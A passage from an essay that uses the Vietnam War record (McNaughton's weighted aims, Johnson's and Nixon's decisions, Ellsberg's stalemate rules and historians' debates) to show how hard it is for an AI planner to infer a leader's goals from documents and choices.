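If a careful exit would save 80% of America's reputation, leaving is better than fighting on when the chance of saving South Vietnam is below 56%. A planner that knew only the stated objective, and weighed nothing else, would fight on even at a 5% chance. The two texts support the same decision when success is likely and opposite decisions when it is doubtful.

By March 1965 McNaughton thought it very doubtful. He wrote that efforts inside South Vietnam would probably not stop the decline without extreme measures against the North or large numbers of American troops. He still did not recommend leaving, because he thought an exit negotiated then would almost certainly humiliate the United States, which makes *g* close to zero. He proposed more effort in the South, preparations to send combat troops, a slower bombing campaign and secret talks. If the war went badly anyway, he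 wanted the United States to look like a "good doctor" that had kept its promises, taken risks, "gotten bloodied" and hurt the enemy badly.

A government with these weights could send soldiers to defend South Vietnam without expecting to save it, because the attempt would protect the government's reputation. A government that wanted only South Vietnam's independence might send the same soldiers to the same places.

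The percentages are also less precise than they look. McNaughton did not explain where they came from. He listed five possible results, from a pacified non-communist South to the loss of the whole country, but did not score the three in between: a coalition government, a partition and a slow war with shifting front lines. A planner would need those scores most, since a negotiated settlement would probably have looked like a coalition or a partition. Elsewhere in the same draft he called progress inside South Vietnam "our main aim", presumably meaning the main thing to work on. He also wrote that one purpose of bombing the North was to show the world how far the United States would go "for a friend", although helping a friend was the one motive he had ruled out.

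McNaughton's top aim seems to have been stable. *American Goals* (2017), a handout for a history course, prints the percentages beside another of his lists, which probably dates from late 1964 and has no percentages. Both lists put protecting America's reputation first and include the wish to avoid taint, but the freedom of the South Vietnamese people is missing from the older one.

### Reputation according to Johnson and Ball

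A planner could not work out what to recommend from McNaughton's weights alone, even if it knew that the president shared them. On 21 July 1965 Johnson met his advisers to decide whether to send many more troops. The State Department's *Notes of Meeting* reproduces the notes taken by his aide Jack Valenti. George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued for cutting losses. He suggested making demands that the Saigon government could not accept, so that it would ask the Americans to leave. He expected South Vietnam to come under North Vietnamese control after that.

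Johnson asked whether other countries would call Uncle Sam a "paper tiger", and whether the United States would lose credibility by breaking the word of three presidents. Ball answered that it would be a worse blow if the mightiest power in the world could not defeat guerrillas.

Ball and Johnson were both talking about America's reputation, but they held different beliefs about the chance of winning and about what foreigners would think of each result. With the same weights, Ball's beliefs lead to withdrawal and Johnson's to escalation. Ball put *p* near zero ("We can't win") and thought *g* would be fairly high if Saigon asked the Americans to leave. McNaughton had noticed the same way out in March, when he wrote that the next coup or anti-American "tantrum" in Saigon might offer an opportunity to leave.

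Some of those present gave less weight to South Vietnam's wishes. Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, said that the Americans had to do what they thought right "regardless of what the Saigon government does". He also thought that clarifying objectives was "good for the world public, but not necessary for governments", because governments already understood them.

### Troops and objectives in 1965

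According to *Phase I in the Build-Up of U.S. Forces*, part of the Pentagon Papers, officials had understood their objectives much less well than Lodge supposed. In July 1965 Johnson approved a force of 44 American and allied battalions, each with roughly 800 to 1,000 soldiers. The study describes this decision as the product of a debate over strategy, "but more basically, a debate over objectives". The government went through three strategies in about four months.

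| Strategy | Battalions | Purpose of the troops |
|---|---|---|
| Security (March) | 6 at most | Guard the bases used for bombing the North |
| Enclaves (April) | 17 | Hold five coastal areas, rescue the South Vietnamese army when necessary, and outlast the enemy |
| Search and destroy (June and July) | 44, with a request for 24 more | Attack the enemy anywhere in the South and defeat him |

In the last step, the aim shifted from denying the enemy victory to defeating him, which the historians call "a subtle change of emphasis". University of Virginia Press' *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 10 June 1965* reports that on 7 June General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, asked for 41,000 combat troops at once and 52,000 later. McNamara's memoir, *In Retrospect*, quotes him as saying that the troops would convince the Viet Cong that they could not win. Officials began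 to talk about beating the enemy outright once they had a plan for a large offensive force, so the new aim seems to have grown out of the options. That aim set no limit on the number of troops, since the number needed depended on how the enemy responded.

McNamara's memorandum to Johnson of 20 July contains both goals. In the extract in *McGeorge Bundy and Robert McNamara*, the object is to show the enemy "that the odds are against their winning". According to Vassar College's *Summary of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara's Memo to President Johnson*, the same memorandum calls for American and allied forces to hunt down and destroy the enemy's main units, with perhaps 500 American deaths a month by the end of the year. A planner who took the war aim from this memorandum could justify either a defensive or an offensive campaign.

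However, the aim may hardly have changed. According to the historians, officials accepted that defeating the enemy was the only way to get a non-communist South Vietnam, the aim Johnson had approved in March 1964. The bombing had not persuaded Hanoi to negotiate, the Saigon government fell on 12 June, and the South Vietnamese army was losing heavily. A president whose aim stayed the same could have moved from six battalions to 44 in response to these setbacks.

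The official aim had also ruled out withdrawal in a policy review in late 1964. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2c* reports that officials rejected withdrawal almost without considering it, because it conflicted directly with the commitment to an independent, non-communist South. If officials had been choosing their aim to fit the available options that autumn, they would at least have considered withdrawal. But they may have been treating a document the president had signed as a constraint, which is weaker evidence of what the president himself wanted.

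### Three courses and a change of wording

During July the president's choice took shape on paper. According to Coleman, Selverstone and Matthews, in *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 2 July 1965*, Johnson and his closest advisers met that day with several very different proposals in front of them. One of them was by McNamara, and seems to be the text in McNamara (1965), in *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*. It offered three courses:

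1. Withdraw on the best conditions the United States could arrange.
2. Carry on with about 75,000 troops, while probably growing weaker.
3. Greatly increase the military pressure and try to start negotiations.

McNamara then gave details of only the third course. In the version of 20 July, McNamara (1965) added to his description of the first course that the conditions would almost certainly humiliate the United States and be "very damaging to our future effectiveness on the world scene". He may have been right, but he judged the option in the same sentence that offered it. In the framing experiments, much smaller differences in wording changed the answers that members of parliament gave.

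McNamara's statement of the aim also changed, from a "favorable settlement" to a "favorable outcome". Basha i Novosejt traces the change to Lodge. McNamara and McNaughton had written "settlement" because they wanted military pressure to lead to negotiations, and Lodge proposed "outcome" because he thought a political settlement unlikely. The final memorandum still recommended political moves alongside the military ones, but a "favorable outcome" could also come without negotiation, for example if the enemy gave up the fight. An AI planner given only the new wording could count that as success just as readily as a settlement.

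One reason for the vagueness is that McNamara did not think it was his job to define the aim. According to Basha i Novosejt, he believed that the State Department and the White House should supply the strategy and his department should work out the forces for it. But Johnson looked to his advisers for courses of action. At the July meeting he asked what the alternatives were, what results he could expect, and whether the United States should simply tell South Vietnam that it was going home. Powell and Cheney had much the same standoff in 1990, except that in 1965 nobody insisted on an answer.

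### A smaller aim in 1967

Two years later, McNaughton drafted a proposal to change the aim openly. Westmoreland had asked for 200,000 more troops, on top of about 470,000 whom Johnson had already approved. McNamara put his name to McNaughton's paper, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* (McNamara, 1967), which compares two responses to the request. Course A was to grant it and widen the war beyond South Vietnam. Course B, which the paper recommends, was to send at most 30,000 more troops and concentrate the bombing on the southern part of North Vietnam.

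Course B had a smaller aim. McNaughton proposed that officials consistently say the only American objective "has been and is" to allow the people of South Vietnam to determine their own future, and that they declare success after the South Vietnamese elections in September. The commitment would end if the South Vietnamese stopped trying. If they elected a government that chose to be neutral and asked the Americans to leave, the Americans should leave. McNaughton admitted that officials had at various times described broader goals to Congress, the public and the Vietnamese. If all went to plan, he wrote, "the definition of 'success' will have been changed".

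In March 1965 McNaughton had given the freedom of the South Vietnamese people 10% of the weight, and now he wanted the government to present something close to it as the only objective. He also argued that the war had already achieved its original purpose, which he described as drawing a line against Chinese expansion. The two drafts are easiest to reconcile if he still cared most about America's reputation, since a government can leave without humiliation if it defines success as something it is about to achieve. He wrote that even if Saigon collapsed and the Americans had to force a compromise, their course would have been honourable "in the eyes of the world". This suggests that McNaughton had a lasting priority and changed the stated aim to suit it, although he was only one official.

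The choice of aim had immediate military consequences. Almost all the enemy forces in the Mekong Delta, in the far south, were local guerrillas. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to move an American division there. In a note in the Pentagon Papers' *U.S. Ground Strategy and Force Deployments*, McNaughton pointed out that if the aim was only to offset North Vietnam's intervention, the United States had already achieved it in the Delta. An AI planner would have had reason to send the division under the 1964 aim but almost none under the 1967 aim.

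The Joint Chiefs opposed the proposal. On 24 May 1967 they argued that Course A, with heavier bombing, would bring a settlement sooner and at less cost, and that with the smaller force the United States could not expect to achieve much beyond its present goals. On 1 June they objected to the narrower aim itself, arguing that it was inconsistent with the policy of March 1964 and would undermine the rationale for much of what the United States had done in the previous two years.

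Each side's aim suited the number of troops it recommended, and either the aim or the number could have come first. McNaughton may have narrowed the aim because he had lost faith in the war, and the Chiefs may have defended the old aim because it justified the forces they wanted. The Pentagon historians headed their account of the eventual decision "The Compromise--Slightly More of the Same". Johnson could compromise on troop numbers without choosing between the aims.

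### What the generals understood

Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general, surveyed Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam for his book *The War Managers* (1977). Nearly 70% of those who replied were uncertain about the war's objectives. They answered after American troops had left, so hindsight may have coloured their replies. But the phrase "an independent non-Communist South Vietnam" is easy to understand, so they were probably uncertain about questions it doesn't answer, such as how much of the country would be enough, or what to do if the Saigon government could not survive without American forces.

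Hugh Arnold counted the justifications that officials gave in public for American involvement in Indochina between 1949 and 1967, and found 22. Officials can give many reasons for wanting one thing and choose among them to suit the audience, so the United States did not necessarily have 22 aims. The reasons still matter once the aim is out of reach. A leader who wanted an independent South Vietnam in order to contain China might accept a communist Vietnam that was hostile to China, but one who wanted it in order to keep a promise to Saigon would not. A planner who knew only the official aim could not tell which substitute a leader would accept.

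### How far to trust the papers

Ellsberg, who was McNaughton's special assistant from 1964, later said that officials marked memoranda from McNamara's office as drafts because other people might see or leak them. In his account, reported by Basha i Novosejt, the memoranda were mainly meant to provide talking points, sometimes for an idea the writer thought was terrible. McNamara boasted to Johnson that virtually everyone in his department was "in the dark" about decisions on Vietnam. A disclaimer on the 1967 draft called it a "first rough draft", and the State Department's editors note that papers of this type were used to circulate ideas and draw out the views of senior officials. Walt Rostow, who had replaced Bundy, told Johnson that the 1967 draft was a reaction against the Joint Chiefs and went a bit too far. A planner that treated every such draft as sincere would learn some aims that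 nobody held.

The percentages of March 1965 are easier to believe. An official who feared leaks would be unlikely to invent a figure as embarrassing as 10% for the freedom of the people his country claimed to be defending. McNaughton also kept a diary that McNamara did not know about. Some months after the decisions of July 1965, he wrote in it that Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, was an "A" man, who wanted to make the enemy back down. He called McNamara a "B" man, who wanted to fight hard and bargain his way out, and himself a "C" man, who would withdraw under the best available cover. The diary supports the view that McNaughton meant what he wrote in March. It is also evidence that he did not speak for the government, because he thought these three senior officials wanted different endings to the war.

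Johnson's view mattered most, and his telephone calls are the closest thing to a record of it. Early in 1965 he told McNamara that he did not think anything would be "as bad as losing" and that he could not see any way of winning. Like McNaughton, he put avoiding defeat first, and he was willing to go on without believing in victory. He did not explain then why losing would be so bad, but at the July meeting he gave the same reason McNaughton had mainly given, America's standing abroad. He had also raised a concern that none of McNaughton's three aims covers, his standing at home, when he asked Senator Richard Russell by telephone on 27 May 1964 whether Congress would not impeach a president who ran out of Vietnam.

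The same day, Johnson asked Bundy what Vietnam was worth to him and to the country. Johnson said he didn't think it was worth fighting for, and he didn't think the United States could get out. Ten weeks after approving the official aim, he had apparently still not made the judgment that Goldfarb and Lindsay leave to people. A planner that took the aim of March 1964 as his settled preference would have attributed to him a decision he was still struggling with.

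The calls and the papers both show general confusion. In March 1965 McNamara told Johnson that they were "drifting from day to day", and McNaughton used the same word for American policy in his draft that month. The two sources differ on McNamara's advice. Late in 1965 he recommended about 400,000 troops for 1966 and 600,000 for 1967, but around the same time he told Johnson that sending 300,000 or 400,000 Americans without being able to guarantee the result was "a terrible risk and a terrible cost".

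In May 1965 the United States stopped bombing North Vietnam for less than a week, supposedly to give negotiations a chance. In another call afterwards, Johnson told McNamara what he would say to the senators who had been pressing him. He would tell them that nobody had expected anything to happen, though he had been willing to be surprised, and that no one had even thanked the administration for the pause. A planner would have been badly misled if it had taken the pause as a sign that Johnson was eager to settle.

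Private statements can also mislead. Johnson usually knew that he was recording a call, while the other person usually did not, and he was a skilled persuader who adjusted what he said to his listener. His later explanations need checking too. In *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops*, he wrote that he had been convinced retreat "would open the path to World War III". The notes of 21 July partly support this, since Lodge made a similar argument in front of him that day, but in those notes Johnson himself talks about credibility.

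Near the end of the July meeting, Johnson also complained that the press should hear more about the government's economic and health projects. Basha i Novosejt finds that he refused to ask Congress for a tax increase that summer because he feared a "war psychosis" would endanger the Medicare and voting rights bills. A planner that scored courses of action by McNaughton's weights would have had no reason to avoid a tax increase, and might have recommended one to pay for the troops.

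## What historians have inferred from the choices made in Vietnam

The papers and recordings from the Vietnam War conflict with one another, so historians have also looked for aims that would explain the series of decisions presidents made. An AI planner would do much the same if it had to learn a leader's aims from his record. Historians still disagree after fifty years, with far more evidence than a planner could expect to have during a war.

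The table lists the main decisions that any account of American aims has to explain. The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one, because a choice shows what a president preferred only if we know what else he could have done.

| | What the president did | What he turned down |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1961 | Kennedy sent thousands more military advisers | Combat troops, which General Maxwell Taylor had recommended |
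| 1964 | Johnson kept the American role limited, apart from air raids in August | A bombing campaign against the North, and a negotiated exit |
| February and March 1965 | Johnson bombed the North and landed combat troops | Talks with Hanoi |
| July 1965 | Johnson approved 100,000 more troops, half of them in private | Withdrawal, and calling up the reserves |
| March 1968 | Johnson limited the bombing and sought talks | Most of the 206,000 extra troops his generals wanted |
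| 1969 | Nixon began withdrawing troops and secretly bombed Cambodia | Immediate withdrawal, and a massive air attack on the North |
| 1970 and 1971 | Nixon invaded Cambodia and backed a South Vietnamese attack into Laos | Talks that might have led to a coalition government in Saigon |
| May 1972 | Nixon bombed the North heavily and mined its main port | Pausing the bombing to encourage talks |
| January 1973 | Nixon signed the Paris agreement, after bombing Hanoi in December | Signing in October 1972 without Saigon |

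### The quagmire

Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who had worked in Kennedy's White House, argued in 1967 that presidents had drifted into the war through many small decisions, each of which they reasonably took to be the last one needed. On this account, they wanted something modest in Vietnam and kept underestimating what it would take to get it. The decisions of 1961 to 1965 fit this explanation very well, since someone who always expects the next step to be enough will take many small steps.

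Private papers suggest that Kennedy and Johnson did not expect a quick victory when they escalated the war in Vietnam. Leslie Gelb, who had directed the writing of the Pentagon Papers, and Richard Betts found in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979) that officials were genuinely optimistic only in late 1953, from 1957 to 1959, in 1962 and early 1963, and in late 1967. Kennedy's decision of 1961 and Johnson's of 1965 both fall outside those periods. Fredrik Logevall reports in *Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam* (2004) that in July 1965 the commandant of the Marine Corps told Johnson that victory would take five years and 500,000 troops. The Army's chief of staff had given him much the same estimate in February.

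Few historians who have read these forecasts still think that presidents stumbled into the war. The decisions alone could not have settled the question, because an optimistic president and a pessimistic one might both have sent another 50,000 men.

### Ellsberg's stalemate machine

Any other explanation has to say why presidents took steps that they did not expect to win the war. Ellsberg proposed one in an essay that, according to Kirkus Reviews (1972), first appeared in 1971 and took aim at Schlesinger's account. In its revised form, Ellsberg (1972), in *Papers on the War*, reduced the presidents' behaviour in a crisis to three rules, which he called the stalemate machine:

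- **Rule 1:** Do not lose South Vietnam to communist control, or seem likely to, before the next election.
- **Rule 2:** Unless Rule 1 requires it, do not take any of ten steps. Roughly in order, these are to bomb South Vietnam or Laos, bomb North Vietnam, send combat troops to Vietnam, send them to Laos or Cambodia, impose wartime controls at home, destroy Hanoi or mine Haiphong harbour, mobilise the reserves, take over the government of South Vietnam, invade the North, and use nuclear weapons.
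- **Rule 3:** Keep the risk of loss in the next six months as low as Rule 2 allows. If it is still significant, take whichever forbidden steps are minimally necessary to make it very low. Within those limits, improve the chance of winning eventually, and never appear to give it up.

The core of this is a short calculation. Number the ten steps in order, with 0 for taking none of them, and let *r*(*k*) be the president's estimate of the chance that South Vietnam will fall within six months if he goes no further than step *k*. If *ε* is the highest risk he will accept, he chooses

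the smallest *k* for which *r*(*k*) ≤ *ε*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *ε* is 0.1. The president thinks the risk is 0.6 if he does nothing new, 0.5 if he bombs Laos, 0.3 if he also bombs the North and 0.05 if he then lands troops. He lands troops because only that brings the risk below *ε*. The calculation includes neither how much he values South Vietnam nor the chance of eventually winning the war. Under Rule 3 he should improve that chance, but only with the kinds of force that he has already had to allow himself. A president who cared deeply about the South Vietnamese and one who cared only about votes would therefore act alike if both followed the rules. Ellsberg accepted that presidents might differ in their mix of motives.

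The rules match the record closely up to 1965. Under Kennedy, American airmen flew combat missions in South Vietnam, and the United States did not go beyond the first step on Ellsberg's list. Johnson's advisers agreed in December 1964 to strike the supply routes in Laos. The bombing of the North followed in February 1965 and the first combat battalions in March, in the order Ellsberg lists them. Johnson stopped there and refused to mobilise the reserves. His refusal to send more troops in 1968 also fits, since half a million Americans were already in Vietnam and a collapse within six months was unlikely.

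But Ellsberg wrote the list after these events and allowed neighbouring steps to change places, so some of the match was guaranteed. Later decisions are a better test. Nixon sent troops into Cambodia in 1970 and mined Haiphong in 1972, which are the fourth and sixth steps. In between, he imposed wage and price controls, but to fight inflation. The Haiphong decision is the most impressive match, because Nixon took it in an election year while South Vietnam was in danger. But the book came out two months after the mining, so Ellsberg had the chance to revise his essay.

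Ellsberg also tested the presidents' statements against their choices. In Senate testimony in May 1970, he argued that the United States had never been trying to let the Vietnamese choose their own government, although five presidents had said it was. He said it had supported only governments that shut communists out of politics, and had worked against popular non-communist politicians who seemed likely to let communists in later. His inference is fairly strong, because presidents could have backed such politicians and repeatedly declined to.

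He compared Vietnam with the Dominican Republic, where American troops intervened in 1965 against forces trying to restore an elected president, Juan Bosch. American officials didn't think communists controlled Bosch, but they feared communists would push him aside within six months. The United States had no long war to lose there and no promises by earlier presidents to keep, yet it made the same kind of choice. This suggests American leaders really did want to prevent communist governments. It doesn't show why, since a second Cuba would have both threatened the country's interests and angered voters.

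### The minimum needed not to lose

Gelb and Betts agree with Ellsberg about most of what presidents did. In their account, every president from Truman to Johnson considered it vital not to let communists take Vietnam by force, because of the consequences abroad and at home. International and domestic pressures also kept them from trying to win outright. Destroying the North Vietnamese government seemed likely to bring war with China or the Soviet Union, and the public would not accept unlimited sacrifices for a small country 8,000 miles away. Until the summer of 1965, presidents did the minimum they thought necessary to avoid defeat. Johnson then did the most he thought feasible. Throughout, presidents did less than their advisers told them victory required.

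Ellsberg's rules and this account predict the same steps up to July 1965, but they differ over why presidents felt pressure not to lose. In Ellsberg's rules, concern about elections is enough to explain it, whereas Gelb and Betts think that leaders of both parties sincerely believed Vietnam mattered to American security. Private briefings between presidents, who had no voters to impress there, support Gelb and Betts. On 19 January 1961, Eisenhower told Kennedy that the United States must defend Vietnam's neighbour Laos, alone if necessary. Sincere belief did not always lead to the same policy, though. In 1962 Kennedy accepted a neutral coalition government in Laos, roughly the kind of settlement that presidents refused in Vietnam.

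Allies also constrained presidents. Truman, Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson each made further American aid to the French or to the government in Saigon conditional on political reform, and each sent the aid without the reforms. Gelb and Betts attribute this to a lack of leverage. Saigon knew that an American withdrawal would hurt the United States as much as South Vietnam, so it never took the threat seriously. American leaders also feared that pressing too hard would bring the government down. An AI planner could easily misread the continued aid as a sign that the presidents did not care about reform.

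Gelb and Betts subtitled their book *The System Worked* because they think American institutions did what the consensus wanted, which was to keep communists from winning, until Congress cut aid to Saigon in 1974 and 1975. On this reading, the choices show a lasting priority, and constraints explain the size and timing of each step. The reading is weakest on how tight those constraints were. Gelb and Betts argue that people who wanted to end the war by escalating always outnumbered those who would let the communists win, but their opinion figures begin in 1965, the year Johnson sent the troops. Logevall argues that sending them sharply increased support for the war. If he is right, the figures measure a constraint that Johnson himself had tightened.

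### Whether Johnson could have left

Logevall thinks Johnson had real freedom to leave in the winter of 1964–65 and chose war. The Senate Democrats most respected on foreign policy opposed escalation, as did several leading newspapers. Among friendly governments, only Australia's was keen to join the fighting. American officials knew that North Vietnam had told U Thant, the UN secretary general, in the autumn of 1964 that it would hold talks with Washington, and that the leader of Burma had agreed to host them. According to a State Department intelligence report of July 1965, Hanoi had "repeatedly" shown interest in negotiations.

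These facts matter because if a negotiated exit was available, Johnson's escalation shows that he preferred a long war with poor prospects. Otherwise, it shows only that he was trapped. Hanoi was willing to talk, but that was not quite an offer. Logevall thinks its leaders would have let the Americans leave without humiliation, but says they were in no mood for major concessions over the South.

The presidential election of 3 November 1964 is the closest this history comes to an experiment. Johnson won 61% of the vote against Barry Goldwater, who had campaigned for a harder war. If fear of the voters had been keeping Johnson in Vietnam, his victory should have eased that fear and moved him towards leaving. Instead, senior officials began secret meetings on polling day about how to prevent a South Vietnamese defeat, and by early December Johnson had agreed to escalate in two phases. Planners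 had hoped all along to put off any escalation until after the vote, so the campaign had delayed a larger war.

Gelb and Betts expected that loosening domestic pressure would have freed Johnson either to disengage or to escalate further, so his decision to escalate is informative. But the war was also changing that winter. *The War Bells Have Rung* (University of Virginia Press) describes how Hanoi had stepped up its aid to the insurgents and was preparing regular units for the South while the government in Saigon fell apart. Johnson might have preferred the limited commitment of 1964 to either a bigger war or an exit, and found it was no longer available.

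The landslide also gave Johnson less freedom than it seems to. A memorandum on the politics of the war, apparently written by Vice President Hubert Humphrey and reproduced by Not Even Past, includes staying in Vietnam as long as necessary among the positions Democrats had stood for in 1964. Voters had rejected Goldwater's plans without endorsing withdrawal. Logevall's own evidence also suggests this, since in early 1965 large majorities supported negotiations but wanted to keep the existing commitment to Saigon. Ellsberg's Rule 1 still applied, because another election was due in 1968 and officials expected South Vietnam to fall within months.

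Humphrey thought the constraint was weak. In February 1965 he told Johnson that this was "the year of minimum political risk" for cutting losses, and that a growing war would raise opposition among the Democrats' own supporters. Johnson kept him out of meetings on Vietnam for most of a year. Johnson had therefore heard the argument that he could leave at little political risk, but he may not have believed it. A constraint that a leader wrongly believes in affects his choices as much as a real one.

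According to Boston Review (2003), most historians have denied that Kennedy ordered a withdrawal from Vietnam, but they usually accept that he told friends he wanted to leave some time after the 1964 election. His case would have been a clearer test of whether leaders' war aims are stable, but he was assassinated a year before the election.

In a rival account, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices*, Francis Bator, who had served on Johnson's national security staff, argues that Johnson's passion for his domestic programme was the key to his Vietnam decisions. In this account, Johnson could not leave because an open defeat would have endangered his bills in Congress, and the same worry kept him from asking for a tax increase, calling up reserves or seeking a declaration of war. Logevall suggests instead that Johnson was secretive because he might have lost an open debate.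 The Medicare and voting rights bills became law within about ten days of the July decision, but the war kept growing for more than two years. This counts against the domestic programme as the whole explanation, although Johnson had more bills to pass and withdrawing troops is harder than not sending them.

Logevall concludes that Johnson cared about three kinds of credibility: the country's abroad, his own in domestic politics, and his standing as a man who did not lose. He gives most weight to the last and thinks Johnson feared personal humiliation. He reaches this view partly by elimination, since allied governments did not think that leaving would cripple American prestige and experienced politicians thought it survivable at home. But Johnson could have been sincerely wrong about both the allies and the voters, in which case the other two motives could still explain his choices.

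An electoral constraint on Johnson loosened for a second time on 31 March 1968, when he announced that he would not stand again. He limited the bombing and later stopped it, but about 540,000 American troops were still in Vietnam when he left office in January 1969. Even with no election of his own to fight, he would not accept defeat. This supports Logevall's emphasis on humiliation, and equally supports Gelb and Betts's view that Johnson believed in the cause. It fits a purely electoral motive less well, though Humphrey was running to succeed him.

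What historians infer about Johnson's aims also depends on which decision they study. By July 1965 he had publicly committed himself, and more than 47,000 American troops were in Vietnam. He had been telling his wife for weeks that he felt trapped, and Logevall thinks that by then he largely was. A historian who studies only the July decision will see that Johnson had few options, but will miss the commitments he made from February onward that removed the others.

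Ellsberg (1999), in *The Desperate Proposal Pattern*, later described a wider tendency that covers this behaviour. Leaders who face certain humiliation soon often choose a course that might bring a much greater disaster later, as long as it gives them some chance of avoiding the humiliation. A five-year war with a doubtful ending was such a course in 1965.

### What Nixon wanted from the Paris agreement

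Nixon had promised "peace with honor". The Paris agreement of 27 January 1973 gave him a ceasefire and the return of American prisoners, and it left President Nguyen Van Thieu's government in power in Saigon for the time being. It also let North Vietnamese troops remain in the South, which they conquered a little over two years later. Historians have attributed three different aims to Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser.

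Nixon and Kissinger said they wanted a lasting settlement and would have enforced it if Congress had not stopped them. The historian Jeffrey Kimball argues in History News Network's *Nixon and Kissinger Obfuscations About Vietnam* that by 1971 they had settled for a "decent interval", a delay between the American departure and the fall of Saigon long enough to save face. Ken Hughes, who studies Nixon's recordings, agrees. He argues in University of Virginia Press' *Fatal Politics* that Nixon kept the war going so that Saigon would not fall before his re-election in 1972. The political scientist Larry Berman calls the peace process a sham designed to continue the conflict, according to UC Davis' *Davis Scholar Finds Vietnam Peace Accord Was Sham*. He thinks Nixon expected Hanoi to break the agreement and planned to respond with American bombing for as long as he was in office.

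| | Lasting settlement | Decent interval | Indefinite bombing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing troops from 1969 | Fits, if the South's army could replace them | Fits | Fits, if aircraft could replace them |
| Bombing and mining in May 1972 | Fits | Fits, since Saigon had to survive the election | Fits |
| Letting Northern troops stay in the South | Hard to explain, unless Hanoi would accept nothing else | Fits | Fits, since they would give a reason to bomb |
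| Pressing Saigon's objections after October 1972 | Fits | Hard to explain | Fits, since bombing needs a government to defend |
| Not bombing the North again in 1973 | Hard to explain, unless politics at home prevented it | Fits | Hard to explain, unless politics at home prevented it |

The largest and most visible decisions, the withdrawals and the bombing of 1972, fit all three aims, so the secret decisions are more useful for telling them apart. In 1969 Kissinger's staff planned Duck Hook, a series of four-day air attacks on North Vietnam, and drafted a speech for Nixon to announce it on 3 November. Nixon dropped the plan, probably in late October, between two large anti-war demonstrations. *Nixon's War* (2025), a chapter in a new Cambridge history of the war, argues that domestic pressure forced him to. The plan suggests that in 1969 he still hoped to force Hanoi to accept his terms,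 and his decision to drop it is evidence of a constraint. Kimball agrees that Nixon's initial goal was to keep Thieu's government and an independent South, so the dispute is mainly about his aims from 1971 onwards.

Kimball's most striking evidence is a note Kissinger wrote in the margin of his briefing book for a secret visit to China in July 1971: "We want a decent interval. You have our assurance." The historian Jussi Hanhimäki reads such talk as a negotiating tactic, meant to persuade China and the Soviet Union to put pressure on Hanoi. That reading is reasonable for words addressed to a foreign government, but it does not apply to what Kissinger told Nixon in the Oval Office on 3 August 1972. In a recording described in Miller Center's *Nixon, Kissinger, and the 'Decent Interval'*, he said they needed a formula that "holds the thing together [for] a year or two", after which Vietnam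 would be a backwater and nobody would care.

The recording is strong evidence that Kissinger would have accepted a settlement he expected to fail. It is weaker evidence about Nixon, who was listening and was less eager than Kissinger for an agreement before the election. It also doesn't show that either man wanted South Vietnam to fall. They may have wanted it to survive but been willing to accept, at minimum, a formula that lasted two years. Historians disagree partly because some treat the least Nixon would accept as his aim.

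On 8 October 1972, Hanoi's negotiator offered a draft that dropped its demand for Thieu's removal, but Thieu rejected the agreement. The historian Pierre Asselin argues that if Nixon had wanted only an interval between American withdrawal and Saigon's defeat, he could have signed with Hanoi alone. Instead, Nixon sent Kissinger back in November with 69 changes that Saigon had asked for. Asselin infers that Nixon and Kissinger hoped at least to preserve the status quo, and *Nixon's War* largely endorses his argument.

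Their later behaviour weakens that inference. The agreement Nixon signed in January still let North Vietnamese troops stay, one of Thieu's main objections. In Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *the legacy of the Paris Peace Accords isn't one of peace*, Logevall recounts that Nixon threatened to cut off American aid unless Thieu went along. A president who wanted a respectable interval also had reason to win Thieu's consent, since a public break with Saigon would have looked like a betrayal. The 69 changes therefore show that Nixon wanted the agreement to look acceptable to Saigon and perhaps to work, but not how much he would give up for either.

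Nixon's re-election in November 1972 might have served as another test of a president's war aims, like Johnson's victory in 1964. Nixon could not run again, so voters no longer constrained his choice between leaving quickly and fighting for better terms. He bombed Hanoi and Haiphong in December and signed the peace agreement in January. But he was also under growing pressure from Congress, because the same elections had strengthened the war's opponents there and the new session was about to begin.

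The best test of Nixon's aims would have been his response when Hanoi violated the agreement. If he wanted a lasting settlement or indefinite bombing, he should have attacked the North, but if he wanted only an interval, he should have let the violations pass. In March 1973 the United States resumed bombing supply routes in Laos and Cambodia, but it did not bomb North Vietnam. On 29 June Congress passed a bill that banned spending on combat anywhere in Indochina after 15 August, and Nixon signed it. By then his lawyer, John Dean, was working with the Watergate prosecutors. Supporters of Nixon can say that he would have bombed the North if he had been politically stronger. Logevall replies that Nixon and Kissinger thought South Vietnam was doomed and did not want to intervene again. Nixon had several months to act before the ban, which favours Logevall, but because of the scandal, his failure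 to bomb the North in those months is weak evidence of what he wanted.

### Where the dispute stands

Historians largely agree on what Johnson expected but still debate how much freedom he had in his decisions. Recent work on Nixon is more evenly divided. Logevall repeated in the anniversary interview that the tapes and documents show Nixon and Kissinger were "gloomy realists" who believed the odds against an independent South Vietnam were growing. *Nixon's War* concedes that the peace failed, but stresses how much the anti-war movement and Congress limited Nixon and calls the agreement the least bad one possible.

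The evidence best supports a mixture of intent and constraint. Presidents from Truman to Johnson wanted to avoid being seen to lose Vietnam, even as advisers, parties and circumstances changed. Constraints explain much of how presidents acted on that aim, such as Johnson's delay until after the 1964 election or Nixon's decision to drop Duck Hook, a planned escalation against North Vietnam. Historians could not establish this from the record of decisions alone. They needed private forecasts to rule out the theory that leaders stumbled into a quagmire, messages from Hanoi to show that Johnson had a diplomatic alternative to escalation, and an Oval Office recording to learn what outcome Kissinger would accept. An AI planner working during the war would have lacked most of this material.

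Johnson's deeper motive is uncertain even with the full archive. Victory would have protected the country's reputation, his party and his pride, and a stalemate would have protected all three for a while. Historians therefore cannot tell from his efforts to avoid defeat which of the three he most feared losing.

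## What can be proved about inferring aims from choices

Historians could not tell what presidents wanted in Vietnam from the presidents' decisions alone. Computer scientists and economists study the general form of this problem, and can prove which parts of a goal we can infer from a record of choices.

### Working back from behaviour to a goal

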